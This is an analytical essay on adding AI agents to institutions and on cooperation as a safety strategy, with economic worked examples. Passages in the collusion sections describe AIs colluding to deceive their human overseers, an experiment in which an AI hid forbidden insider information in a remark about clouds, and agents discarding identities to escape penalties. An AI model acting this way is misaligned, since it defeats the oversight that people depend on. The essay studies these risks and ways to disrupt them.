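# Adding AI to existing institutions, and cooperation as a safety strategy

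## What institutions do and how AI can be added to them

Adding artificial intelligence (AI) to existing institutions is a proposed strategy for making advanced AI safer. Markets, courts and scientific journals already coordinate large numbers of people who want different things and have little reason to trust one another. Supporters of the strategy want to add AI systems to these institutions, under the same rules and checks, instead of building one dominant system or replacing the institutions with automated ones. One version comes from the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that argues for voluntary cooperation among humans and AIs.

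Much safety research studies whether a single system is aligned, meaning whether it pursues what the people it should serve want. The institutional strategy also covers conflicts between different users' aims, which can arise even if every AI agent does exactly what its own user wants. These agents, which are systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal, now make purchases, send messages and run code for different people.

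### Rules, roles and the cost of a deal

The economic historian Douglass North (1991), in *Institutions*, defined institutions as "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". They range from constitutions and property rights to customs and taboos. McGinnis's *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (2020), a handbook to the research tradition that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom helped to found, quotes her definition of institutions as the prescriptions with which people organise repeated, structured interactions. McGinnis adds that an institution is a resource as well as a constraint, because it opens options that nobody acting alone would have. For example, a court that stops traders from keeping customers' deposits also gives strangers a reason to hand over a deposit. In short, an institution is a lasting set of rules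 and roles that turns many people's actions into a joint outcome. In his lecture *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), North distinguished institutions, the rules of the game, such as peer review, from organisations, the players, such as a publishing company.

North argued that people cooperate fairly easily when the same few deal with each other repeatedly and know how the others behaved last time. Cooperation is hard to sustain in one-off dealings among many strangers, which is how most modern trade works. Institutions help by making cooperation more rewarding or cheating less rewarding.

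North's example of a market that lacks much of this help is the suq, the bazaar of North Africa and the Middle East. Weights and measures there are only partly standard, nobody publishes prices, and traders continually search for particular partners. They haggle constantly and make money by knowing more than the other side. Long-distance trade needed something better, and over time merchants acquired standard weights, notaries and their own law courts. These arrangements do four jobs that recur in most institutions: they signal what a thing is and what it is worth, match people who could gain from dealing with each other, settle disputes, and punish cheats, which merchants often did by shunning them.

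All four jobs affect transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, striking a deal and enforcing it. Suppose a seller values a used machine at 60 and a buyer values it at 100. At a price of 80, each is 20 better off, so the sale creates a gain of 40. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Now suppose that inspecting the machine, drafting a contract and guarding against non-payment cost 50 in all. The sale would then leave the pair 10 worse off overall, so no price could make it worthwhile for both, and the machine goes unsold. If a trusted certificate and a cheap court cut those costs to 5, the same sale goes through and leaves a gain of 35.

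Costs of this kind are large in practice. North cites an estimate that transacting took up 45 percent of US gross national product in 1970. Agents that search, draft and check cheaply could therefore revive many deals. However, the arithmetic does not determine who gets the 35, and North thought that formal rules usually serve whoever had the bargaining power to write them. Part of the original 50 may also have paid for a check that protected someone outside the deal, such as a neighbour of the factory, who would lose that protection if the check were cut.

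### What cooperation requires of AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field that would use AI to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It sorted the necessary capacities into four groups: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Each addresses a kind of failure that the ones before it do not.

Suppose two researchers are choosing a problem to work on. One insists on problem C and would like the other to join, while the other will work on anything as long as they work together. If the second does not know what the first prefers, they may end up on different problems, which is worse for both. Knowing the first researcher's preference is enough to prevent this. In other situations, both sides know exactly what the other wants and still need to talk. Two hunters do best if they hunt a stag together,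 but a hunter who goes after the stag alone does worse than one who hunts a hare. A hunter can solve this by announcing a plan to hunt the stag, because a hunter who expects to be believed has every reason to follow through.

Talk fails in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by defecting (cheating) whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a conditional commitment would solve this problem. If one player binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other does best by cooperating too. The commitment must be credible, so the player who makes it must be unable to break it or would have to lose too much by doing so. Strangers can seldom arrange this by themselves. Institutions help by linking one encounter to later ones, attaching a reputation to a name, or changing the payoffs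 directly through rewards and penalties.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish vertical from horizontal problems. The vertical problem is whether an agent does what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants, and the horizontal problem is whether two principals can reach a good arrangement, with or without agents between them. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one, because two perfectly loyal agents can still lead their principals into a ruinous dispute.

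Skill at cooperating is not good in itself, because it also helps some parties collude, that is, cooperate in ways that harm others whom the rules should protect, as when sellers fix prices or reviewers take payment from authors. Understanding what another party wants makes an agent a better partner, but it also makes the agent better at threats. Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. They reason that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. They support the hypothesis with two theoretical arguments and a broad reading of biological and human history. It depends heavily on the gains being widely shared, a condition that would not be met if a few well-equipped firms faced many unequipped customers.

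### Participant, representative, official

An AI system can enter an institution in three different roles, and the consequences of an error differ between them.

As a participant, an AI trades, submits manuscripts or files claims like any other party. As a representative, it does these things for a principal, who gave it instructions and bears the consequences of the bargain. As an official, it applies the rules to others: it reviews the manuscript, arbitrates the claim or decides which seller a marketplace will suspend. All three roles have some basis in practice. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes markets in which agents can act as buyers, sellers, intermediaries and evaluators, with purpose-built payment systems dating from 2025. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) cites two scientific venues, Agents4Science and aiXiv, where agents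 have served as authors and reviewers.

A participant's mistakes mostly harm itself, its counterpart and its operator, the person or organisation that runs it and can be held accountable for it. A representative's mistakes harm its principal, who may not notice them for some time. An official's mistakes harm people who did not choose it and often cannot avoid it. Accountability therefore matters most for officials, and an identifiable party must explain the decision, respond to any challenge and correct the decision if it was wrong. The roles can also overlap awkwardly, since the same underlying model may write a paper for a customer and review it for a journal.

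### Why a fine can miss an AI agent

Institutions discipline participants and representatives largely through penalties. The prisoner's dilemma shows what a penalty has to achieve. Let two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets 0. An authority detects a defector with probability *p* and then imposes a fine *F*, so that defecting costs *pF* on average. One player's payoffs are then:

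| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 − *pF* | 1 − *pF* |

Without a fine, defecting is better in both columns, by 2 in the first and by 1 in the second. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Once the expected fine *pF* exceeds 2, cooperating is better in both columns, which makes it the dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever the other player does. An expected fine between 1 and 2 is not enough, because a player who expects the other to cooperate still gains by defecting. A fine of 10 with a one in four chance of detection gives an expected fine of 2.5, which is enough. If the authority catches only one defector in ten, the fine must be above 20.

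Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, analyses a gentler version based on Ostrom's principles for durable institutions, in which sanctions start low and rise with each offence. Each player's penalty grows in proportion to their number of past defections, until defecting is no longer worthwhile. Harré notes that somebody must pay for the monitoring and enforcement, so a rule can secure cooperation and still cost more than it brings in.

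Both versions assume that a player who cheats is still there when the penalty is imposed. People can't easily change identity, but an AI agent can take a new name, or its operator can delete it and start an identical copy with a clean record, which also resets Harré's counter to zero. Suppose a new identity costs 0.2. An agent that can abandon its old identity then loses at most 0.2 if the authority catches it. With a one in four chance of detection, the expected penalty is at most 0.05, far short of 2. Raising the fine from 10 to 10,000 does not increase that penalty, because the agent can replace its identity instead of paying. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares this tactic to the "phoenix company", a firm that its owners close and refound to shed its debts.

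The deterrent returns if the operator pays, because the operator remains after the copy has gone, chooses how to build and deploy the next one, and faces the full expected cost of 2.5. If nobody can find the operator, a deposit can also deter the agent. When the chance of detection is one in four, an agent that must deposit more than 8 before it may trade again can expect to lose more than it gains. Gatta and colleagues study a related problem with a mathematical model of reputation. A good reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it a reason to stay honest but also lets it steal more before it leaves. Reputation alone may not restrain an agent that can start again cheaply. Deposits help in their model, but they also make honest operation more expensive and can lower the effort that an honest agent puts in.

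Making the operator pay requires identifying the operator, which is not yet routine. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) says the ability to link an agent's harmful act to its operator is missing, and presents a protocol that lets authorised investigators and the company hosting the model trace an act to a customer's account. The protocol covers agents that run on a vendor's servers, but not models that people download and run privately. Other schemes would give agents verifiable digital identities or keep logs of what a user permitted, but the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that these were at an early stage and that it was not yet known whether they would work at scale.

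Some legal scholarship holds that even perfect tracing would not be enough. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls the tie between an agent's acts and a human "thin" identity. It argues that the law will also need "thick" identity, a way to identify the agents themselves as units with stable goals, so that it can reward and punish them directly, much as it can hold an employee liable as well as the employer. Törnberg would hold identifiable human or organisational operators accountable. The disagreement depends partly on whether an agent has anything to lose. A fine cannot deter an agent with no assets and a disposable name, so for now it is safer to hold the operator liable. The case for thick identity gets stronger as agents' actions become harder for their operators to foresee.

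### When officials make the same mistake

Replacing officials with copies of one AI model can weaken a safeguard against bad judgement. Institutions often ask several people to judge the same case, and how well this works depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose three reviewers each give the wrong verdict on a paper 10 percent of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, or if all three err, which has a probability of 0.001. The panel is therefore wrong 2.8 percent of the time, less than a third as often as a single reviewer. If the reviewers are instead copies of one model that has the same error rate and always responds alike, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the second and third opinions add no protection. They may even do harm if an editor takes the unanimous verdict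 for strong evidence.

Real panels of models fall between these extremes, rather close to the bad one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. The majority of a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one.

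Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which falls from *k* when errors are uncorrelated to 1 when they are perfectly correlated. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 effective votes, and adding more judges at the same correlation would not raise the number above about 2.6.

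Newer models have since overtaken those on the panel, but it isn't clear that better models would fix the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models that are individually accurate, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. The majority sometimes outvoted the models that were right, which is some reason to prefer procedures that allow a lone dissenter's reasons to be considered, as an appeal can.

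All this evidence comes from questions with an agreed answer. The harm from correlated errors, the mistakes that several judges make together, is harder to measure when the judgement is contested, as with the merit of a paper. Using models from different developers is still a sensible precaution, though drawing on seven model families helped Kohli's panel only a little.

### Layering and replacement

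Any of the three roles can be part of either layering or replacement. Layering means adding AI while keeping the institution's rules, final authority and routes of appeal. For example, a journal layers AI onto peer review when it lets a model draft a referee's report but leaves the decision to the editor and lets authors contest that decision. Replacement means that a new set of rules, or the AI system's own output, determines decisions instead. Institutions regularly amend their rules through their own procedures, and such amendments still count as layering.

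North's observation that institutions "evolve incrementally" gives some support to layering. A working court or market reflects long trial and error that nobody could easily write down and rebuild, and people already know where to complain. But keeping the old rules also preserves the bargaining power that shaped them.

Törnberg raises a more specific difficulty. Human institutions rely on facts about humans that no rule mentions: people keep the same identity for life, they take months to write a paper, and two reviewers bring partly independent expertise. All three can change with agents. A journal could keep the same rules and still get far more submissions than it can review, and reviewers who share the same blind spots. Törnberg therefore wants researchers to compare matched groups of agents under rules imported from human science and under rules written for machines. One candidate rule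 is that operators must earn the right to submit papers by supplying adequate reviews. Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that uses several such rules, and presents the rules as propositions to test.

Written rules are also only part of what holds an institution together. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, starts from a theory in which ordinary members do most of the punishing, by criticising, excluding or refusing to deal with people who break shared norms. Courts and legislatures mainly tell members which acts deserve punishment. Under this theory, an AI agent that obeys every written rule can still weaken an institution by replacing a person who would have noticed a breach and objected. The essay recommends that developers build agents that can detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour provoked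 them, adjust, and help enforce norms. This is a research programme, and it is not yet known whether such agents can be built.

Automation can also, in practice, leave an institution's rules in place while removing people's ability to object. Harré describes an automated system at Amazon that scheduled workers for consecutive shifts less than eight hours apart. The schedules complied with company policy, but workers had no say in the system's design and no quick way to contest a shift. Absences, safety incidents and eventually protests followed before the company abandoned the system. Although the written policy stayed in force, this was not layering as defined above, because workers had no effective way to appeal.

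## The Foresight Institute's argument for voluntary cooperation among humans and AIs

The Foresight Institute's case for adding AIs to the institutions people already use appears in *Gaming the Future*, a book that Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson published in 2022. Duettmann (2024), in a revised *Gaming the Future*, describes its subject as technologies for "intelligent voluntary cooperation". An interaction is voluntary in this sense if each party is free to refuse it. The argument about AI has five steps:

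1. People want different things, and nobody knows how to rank or combine their goals correctly. The goals of future AIs will vary even more.
2. Voluntary exchange serves many goals at once, because people mostly agree to deals that they expect to benefit from. It also lets them use knowledge that they don't have themselves. Civilization is therefore already a superintelligence, a system that solves problems better than any individual can, and it serves people.
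3. A singleton, meaning a single actor, human or AI, that dominates the world, would be dangerous both before and after it took power. The mere expectation of one could provoke a war, and an AI that succeeded would need values that nobody can specify.
4. Constitutions have restrained powerful institutions by dividing power and by giving each official no more of it than the job requires. They do this without relying on anyone's good character.
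5. AIs should therefore enter the existing framework as many small players that hold one another in check. Nobody should try to build a single AI that rules well.

The conclusion holds only if no player is large relative to the rest and nobody can win by force, whether by hacking or by physical attack.

### Civilization as a superintelligence

*Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of the Foresight Institute's book, compares civilization to a large computer program. Programmers write such a program as many specialised parts, rather than one piece that contains all the information it needs. The parts send requests to one another, and each can use the others' abilities without any information about how they work. An economy links people and organisations similarly. A hospital that orders a scanner draws on the knowledge of physicists and metalworkers whom its staff will never meet. These people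 don't have to agree on what the economy as a whole is for, and *Welcome New Players* treats this as a safety feature because there is no overall goal to get wrong.

The claim that this system serves people rests on consent. People usually accept a deal only if they expect to gain from it, so a world with more voluntary deals should tend to be better for everyone by their own standards. The Foresight Institute's *Overview* presents this as a rule of thumb and cites falling violence and improvements in health and education as evidence. That evidence is mixed, because clean water and universal schooling depended heavily on taxes and compulsory attendance, which people could not refuse.

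Deals can also harm people outside them. Computers give off heat, so a large enough population of AIs could warm the Earth through trades that every participant agreed to. What counts as voluntary is also sometimes unclear. Some Amish communities in North America object to displaying bright orange safety triangles on their buggies. Whether a law requiring the triangles violates the principle of voluntary cooperation depends on whether roads are private property or a shared resource, which the principle does not settle.

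Consent may not protect the people who give it, either. People make systematic mistakes, and an AI that understood them better than they understood themselves could offer terms they would accept and later regret. Screening out such offers would require a standard for what is good for people, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The danger of expecting a singleton

Several countries can deliver nuclear weapons. If one of them believes that a rival, or a rival's AI, will soon be able to take over the world, it has a reason to attack while it still can. The Foresight Institute calls this first-strike instability.

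Suppose a government values its independence at 100 and rates the harm from a war at 60. If an attack would certainly stop the takeover, the government gains by attacking once it thinks the takeover is more than 60 percent likely. Because this depends on what the government believes, fear of even a technically impossible takeover could start a war. If the harm were 95, which is plausible with nuclear retaliation, the government would have to be more than 95 percent sure. The argument is therefore more convincing for sabotage and cyberattacks, which harm the attacker less, than for nuclear war. It also applies to a world of many players if one of them seems about to pull far ahead, so spreading AI widely helps only if it makes a sudden lead look unlikely.

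Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked with Miller on some of the ideas behind the book, gives a reason why rivals might hold back. The key assumption in his *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) is that AI could increase the world's resources enormously and that each doubling of an actor's resources is worth about as much to it as the last. Suppose two rivals each hold half of today's resources and AI multiplies the total by 1,000. An equal split gives each rival 1,000 times what it has now, or about ten doublings. Taking 90 percent would give one of them 1,800 times as much, which is less than one further doubling. If the loser of a race kept only what it has today, a rival would need to be more than 92 percent sure of winning before racing became better than sharing. Drexler adds that no one can justifiably be that confident about an AI race. But he concedes that abundance does not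 provide security, since a state will still worry about what a richer neighbour could do to it.

If a singleton did take power, the outcome would depend on its values, and the Foresight authors doubt that anyone could get those right. Philosophers have never settled what people should want, and an AI's goals could change as it develops. Caring for children, for example, helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but parents now value their children for their own sake. An AI might likewise come to value something that it first pursued as a means to another goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has argued that almost any advanced AI would want to continue existing and to acquire resources. The Foresight authors think it is very hard to predict much else about what such an AI would want.

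They would therefore control how AIs can pursue their goals rather than the goals themselves. A desire for resources does little harm if an AI can get them only through deals that others are free to refuse. As long as AIs live in a voluntary world with many powerful actors, the authors write, "we need not worry about their goal structure". This is a strong claim, and it depends heavily on both conditions.

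### The constitutional analogy

The authors' main precedent for controlling powerful actors without trusting them is the US Constitution. It gave each official the least power that the job required and set institutions against one another, so that ambitious people would get in each other's way. James Madison, one of its main designers, wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". The authors think the framers mainly wanted to prevent tyranny and accepted slower government to do so. For AI, the authors likewise recommend ruling out the worst outcomes before looking for the best one.

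Computer scientists call a similar principle least privilege. A program that sorts a list needs access only to that list, but on most computers it runs with all of its user's permissions, so a faulty or malicious sorting program could delete all the user's files. Under least privilege, it would receive only the list. A president's powers are similarly limited, since the president needs Congress to raise money and a court to convict anyone.

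The precedent is encouraging, but it comes from a narrow range of cases. The Constitution divided power among people of roughly similar ability, who could not inspect one another's thoughts and found it hard to conspire in large numbers. It also left millions of enslaved people unprotected for more than seventy years, even while the branches of government checked one another. Checks among the powerful don't necessarily protect people without power, and humans could be in that position among advanced AIs.

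### How small the players must be

A small player has good reason to uphold a framework of voluntary exchange, because it gets most of what it wants through other people's efforts and would lose a fight. An actor with 2 percent of the world's power faces others who are together 49 times as strong, but one with 45 percent faces others who are only about 1.2 times as strong and would all have to unite to keep even that advantage. The Foresight Institute warns that respect for consent could collapse at this point, because it depends on everyone expecting everyone else to respect it.

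Players are hard to count because a thousand copies of one AI model may hold separate accounts but act as a single large player if they share a developer and a set of goals. The Foresight Institute also acknowledges that building powerful AI favours very large companies, which can collect the necessary data.

One remedy, proposed by the researcher Andrew Trask, uses encryption that lets computers work on data without decrypting it. Alice encrypts her neural network and sends it to Bob, who trains it on his data without being able to copy the network. Alice decrypts the result, encrypts it again with a different key, and sends it to Carol for more training. The three can then build a network together without giving their data to a central company. The Foresight Institute concedes that the technique is too expensive to use at large scale for now, so it does not yet do much to keep players small.

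### Secure computers and mutual monitoring

The Foresight Institute's chapter on AI begins with an assumption: "Let's pretend we have achieved computer security." The argument depends heavily on this, because an AI that can break into computers can take money, secrets and computing power without anyone's consent.

The Foresight Institute cites seL4 as an example of provably secure software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. A computer-checked proof shows that it meets its security specification, and a team of expert attackers trying to break it reported no progress. But the proof assumes that the hardware is sound, and showing that a manufacturer has not hidden a flaw in a chip is very expensive. Most software runs on older systems that have no such proof. The Institute would confine this software to sealed compartments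 on top of secure foundations and replace it gradually.

The world's computers are still far from meeting this condition. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in software from the company SolarWinds and used it to get into several US government departments, including the one that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

Attacking many different systems at once used to require many skilled people to find the flaws and write code to exploit them. AI can now do much of this work. Even in the 2010s, a winning program in a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, found unknown flaws and exploited them without human help. Once such an attack works, repeating it against another victim takes almost no extra effort.

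None of this makes secure computing impossible. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, which attackers can then no longer exploit. Drexler expects AI to write programs together with proofs that they work, which could make software like seL4 much cheaper to produce. But the Foresight argument depends on secure computers being in place before AIs become strong enough to exploit insecure ones widely, and people would first have to replace or confine most of the software now in use.

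Secure software would not stop physical threats such as a bomb or an armed robot. For these, the book proposes that many parties monitor one another, so that no single guard can become the new ruler. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Duettmann described an arrangement in which many actors would agree on which AI capabilities are too dangerous to develop, then enforce the agreement together through cryptographic monitoring. The book describes a related scheme in which developers test their own models and share only the results with outside evaluators, who can check compliance without seeing how a model works. But someone must still decide what happens to a developer who fails the test or never signed up. Forcing that developer to comply would mean the arrangement is no longer voluntary for everyone, yet the framework needs some coercion, and its members need a way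 to agree on when to use it.

### Would AIs leave humans out?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that even if both conditions hold for each AI separately, people would still be in danger because the AIs could join forces. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thinks the obvious outcome is that the twenty cooperate with each other and not with people. If each AI held 4 percent of the world's power and humans held the remaining 20 percent, no single AI would be large, but together they would have four times as much power as humans.

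His reason is that superintelligences could reason about one another's code and work out which promises were reliable, but people could not follow that reasoning well enough to join in. The AIs would not need to share goals, because two AIs that would each prefer to rule alone can still do better by dividing the world than by fighting over it. The Foresight Institute accepts part of this argument. It hopes that programs able to read each other's code will make new forms of cooperation possible, but it also warns that AIs could become better than humans at making binding commitments.

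One sympathetic critic of the book takes a position between the two sides, arguing that AIs will probably cooperate better with each other than with people, since they could exchange ideas in richer forms than words and settle a negotiation within seconds. However, an AI may be unsure what code another AI is running, and its goals may not fit a neat formula that could be merged with another AI's. A united bloc of AIs might therefore take a long time to form, and people would have some bargaining power until then. The critic is not sure how valuable that time would be.

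Cats and the Amish illustrate the range of possible outcomes. Cats are good at getting people to feed them and take them to the vet, but people agree among themselves to neuter cats, and the cats have no influence over that decision. The Amish are in a much stronger position. For example, they can negotiate lower medical fees because doctors can rely on their promise not to sue. But they depend on a surrounding society they don't control, and although they are thriving in North America, their communities in Europe did not last.

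The Foresight Institute and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they imagine different degrees of inequality. The Institute mostly considers differences in power like those between human societies. Yudkowsky is thinking of a gap closer to the one between humans and chimpanzees, and a better balance of power among humans does little for chimpanzees.

### What humans could still sell

The Foresight authors also give a positive reason for AIs to deal with people, which is comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in whatever it can produce by giving up less than others would. It can have one even if someone else is better at everything. Suppose one hour of work by an AI or a person produces the following amounts:

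| Worker | Units of code | Or meals | Code given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 2 units of code for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only 1. Both therefore gain from trading at any rate between 1 and 2 units of code per meal. At a rate of 1.5, the person can cook for an hour and trade the meal for 1.5 units of code, 50 percent more than they could have written in that time. The AI can program for an hour and trade the code for about 67 meals, when it could have cooked only 50.

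So the person gains from the trade but still earns very little. An hour of the person's work brings in 1.5 units of code, while an AI hour is worth 100, so the person earns 1.5 percent of the price of an AI hour. If an AI hour costs $10, that is 15 cents an hour, or $1.50 for a ten-hour day. If competition among AI providers then cuts the price to $1, the person's daily pay falls to 15 cents. Code and meals would also become cheaper, so the person could buy as much of them as before. Land and energy might not, especially if AI operators were bidding for them too. A person who needed $1 a day for rent and power could manage on $1.50 but not on 15 cents.

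Transaction costs could prevent the trade. The two sides together can gain at most 1 unit of code from each meal, because the AI would give up 1 more unit of code to cook it than the person would. An AI produces 1 unit of code in 36 seconds. If finding a cook, agreeing on terms and checking the food took more than 36 seconds of AI time per meal, no price would leave both sides better off.

The Foresight Institute suggests that people could keep up with AI by combining with it or by improving their own abilities through biotechnology. Chess is a discouraging precedent for partnerships with AI, since the best player is now a program that does not benefit from a human partner.

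The example also assumes that the AI has to buy what it wants. Orangutans can do things that humans can't, but people rarely trade with them and often clear the forests where they live. The Foresight Institute itself blames the mistreatment of animals on the lack of voluntary arrangements between species. Comparative advantage can explain why a person with secure rights would gain from trading with an AI, but it doesn't make those rights secure. If human labour became this cheap, people's incomes would depend much more on what they owned, such as land or shares in AI companies, and on whether AIs and their operators respected that ownership.

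### How to make collusion fail

Yudkowsky raises a further problem with using AIs to check other AIs. Suppose one AI designs microscopic machines and another inspects the designs for danger. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the inspector's is to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half of the universe to any inspector that approves its design. If the inspector can verify this commitment, both AIs can advance their goals by deceiving the people using them.

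Drexler thinks that people can prevent such plots by organising the work differently. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, he listed five conditions that help collusion and five contrasting ones that disrupt it. He also described design choices that would bring about the disruptive conditions and that developers would have other reasons to adopt:

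| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Ask several systems for competing proposals |
| A plot can survive some defectors | One defector can ruin the plot | Use varied critics, any of which can expose a deception |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories or opposed goals | Give proposers and critics independent or conflicting objectives |
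| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Single decisions that are mostly hidden from others | Use fixed systems with no memory of earlier tasks |
| Everyone knows the situation, and knows that the others know it | Participants lack this shared knowledge | Give each system only the information its task requires |

Both the number of critics and their diversity matter. If each critic independently has a 20 percent chance of exposing a plot, the plot has an 80 percent chance of success with one critic, about 11 percent with ten, and about 1 percent with twenty. If the critics were identical, the chance would stay at 80 percent however many there were. Kohli's panel of nine models suggests that real diversity will be hard to achieve.

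Yudkowsky's example is close to the best case for collusion, because it has only two participants and at least one can verify the other's commitments. Drexler also considers systems intelligent enough to infer, almost in isolation, that others like them exist. He argues that such systems would also infer the existence of judges and competitors unlike them, and conclude that a plot was too risky. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote that the usual argument for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions". Neither side has shown what would happen among superintelligent systems, and Drexler himself calls for deeper study of the strategies that would rely on them.

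His precautions also have drawbacks. Systems without memory can't learn from earlier tasks, systems with limited information may give worse answers, and twenty critics cost more to run than one. A developer under commercial pressure may not adopt these precautions unless customers or regulators demand it. Limits on communication may also be hard to enforce. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had negative inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. It was allowed to discuss the weather, so it hid a warning in a remark about clouds on the horizon. A second AI decoded the message and adjusted its investment advice.

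### AI as a service

Drexler also has a different idea of what AI should be. The Foresight Institute expects AIs to become players that have their own goals and make bargains, while *Framework for a Hypercapable World* treats intelligence as a resource that people can apply to tasks. A trained model is a fixed object that people can copy, combine with other models and assign to thousands of different jobs. Natural selection gave animals strong survival instincts, but developers select models for how well they perform tasks, and Drexler sees no reason why this must make survival a model's underlying goal.

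Drexler would organise AI systems much as people already organise large projects. To plan a railway, for example, several AI models would propose competing routes and criticise one another's plans. People would choose a plan, with advice from other AI systems on problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems would then do separate parts of the work, each with a defined task, budget and level of authority. Other systems would monitor progress, and people would revise the plan as results came in. Drexler points out that human organisations sent spacecraft to the Moon in this way, although no single person understood the whole project.

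This structure is supposed to remove the motive for taking control. An AI that has to finish a task on time and within budget does best by using fewer resources, so it has no reason to accumulate them. People can discard a proposal before anyone acts on it, and every plan includes steps for changing the plan. Drexler accepts that an AI with an unlimited, long-term goal probably would seek resources and try to avoid being shut down, but he thinks developers can get superintelligent performance without building one. His earlier *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) similarly argues that people can use AIs more intelligent than themselves without having to trust them. He still considers deceptive models and human misuse real risks, which he sees as problems for engineers and governments to solve.

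Accountability is easier to establish in Drexler's model than in the Foresight model, because a person or organisation chose the plan and assigned each task. When an AI player makes its own bargains, responsibility is harder to assign, especially if the AI has no operator. But the quality of the human choice in Drexler's model depends on how well the chooser understands the plans. If the plans are too complicated to judge without AI advisers, people depend on those advisers to disagree honestly, and could gradually lose influence while still approving every plan.

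The essay *AGIs as collectives* helps to show how services could become more like players. It distinguishes a system of specialised services from a collective of generally intelligent AIs. Members of a collective may start out as copies of one another, but they can switch roles, and each may have ambitious goals of its own. The essay points out that no single human was clever enough to take the world from chimpanzees, but millions of humans who shared what they learned could. Competition within a collective could also push the group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies makes the world less safe for chimpanzees. Today's AI agents have features of both systems and collectives. They usually work on bounded tasks, as Drexler recommends, but the models behind them are general enough to fill almost any role.

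Which model prevails will depend partly on what people want to buy. A system that does the job and stops works well for someone who needs a document translated, but someone who wants to get richer may prefer an agent that looks for opportunities, holds money and makes deals with little supervision. Drexler may be right that no worthwhile project requires such an agent, but that won't stop people from building one if they expect it to make money.

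## Markets in which AI agents bargain for people

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier proposes giving everyone an AI agent that makes deals for them. These agents would settle many of the conflicts that people now leave to governments, such as conflicts over traffic fumes or ugly buildings. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

### Coase's cattle and Krier's delivery truck

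The economist Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, explained the underlying idea with cattle that stray onto a neighbour's land and damage the crops. Suppose one more steer earns a rancher $50 a year and destroys $30 worth of a farmer's crops. If the law makes the rancher liable, the rancher pays the $30 and keeps the steer. If it doesn't, the rancher still keeps the steer, because the farmer would offer at most $30 for its removal, less than the $50 it earns. Now suppose the damage is $70. A liable rancher gives up the steer, and a rancher who isn't liable gives it up in return for a payment of between $50 and $70. Whether the rancher keeps the steer depends on whether it earns more than it destroys, and the law determines only who pays.

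This result, the Coase theorem, assumes that bargaining costs nothing. Where the rancher isn't liable, the steer that does $70 of damage will stay if reaching a deal costs more than $20. According to a survey of the theorem on the legal website FindLaw, Coase wanted the legal system to minimise harm and costs, broadly understood.

Krier thinks AI could make bargaining so cheap that many more of these deals would happen. A personal agent would learn its user's preferences in detail. For example, it might learn that the user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays, or would share a car to work if this added less than ten minutes to the trip. It could then negotiate with millions of other agents. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies.

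In Krier's main example, a family whose child has asthma lives on a street that a diesel delivery truck could use. The family's agent broadcasts a price for entry, and the truck's agent compares the total price set by households along the street with the cost of a detour. If the detour costs $3, the truck's agent will pay a total of $2 to use the street, but will choose the detour if the total is $4. When a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, the agents drop the price to zero.

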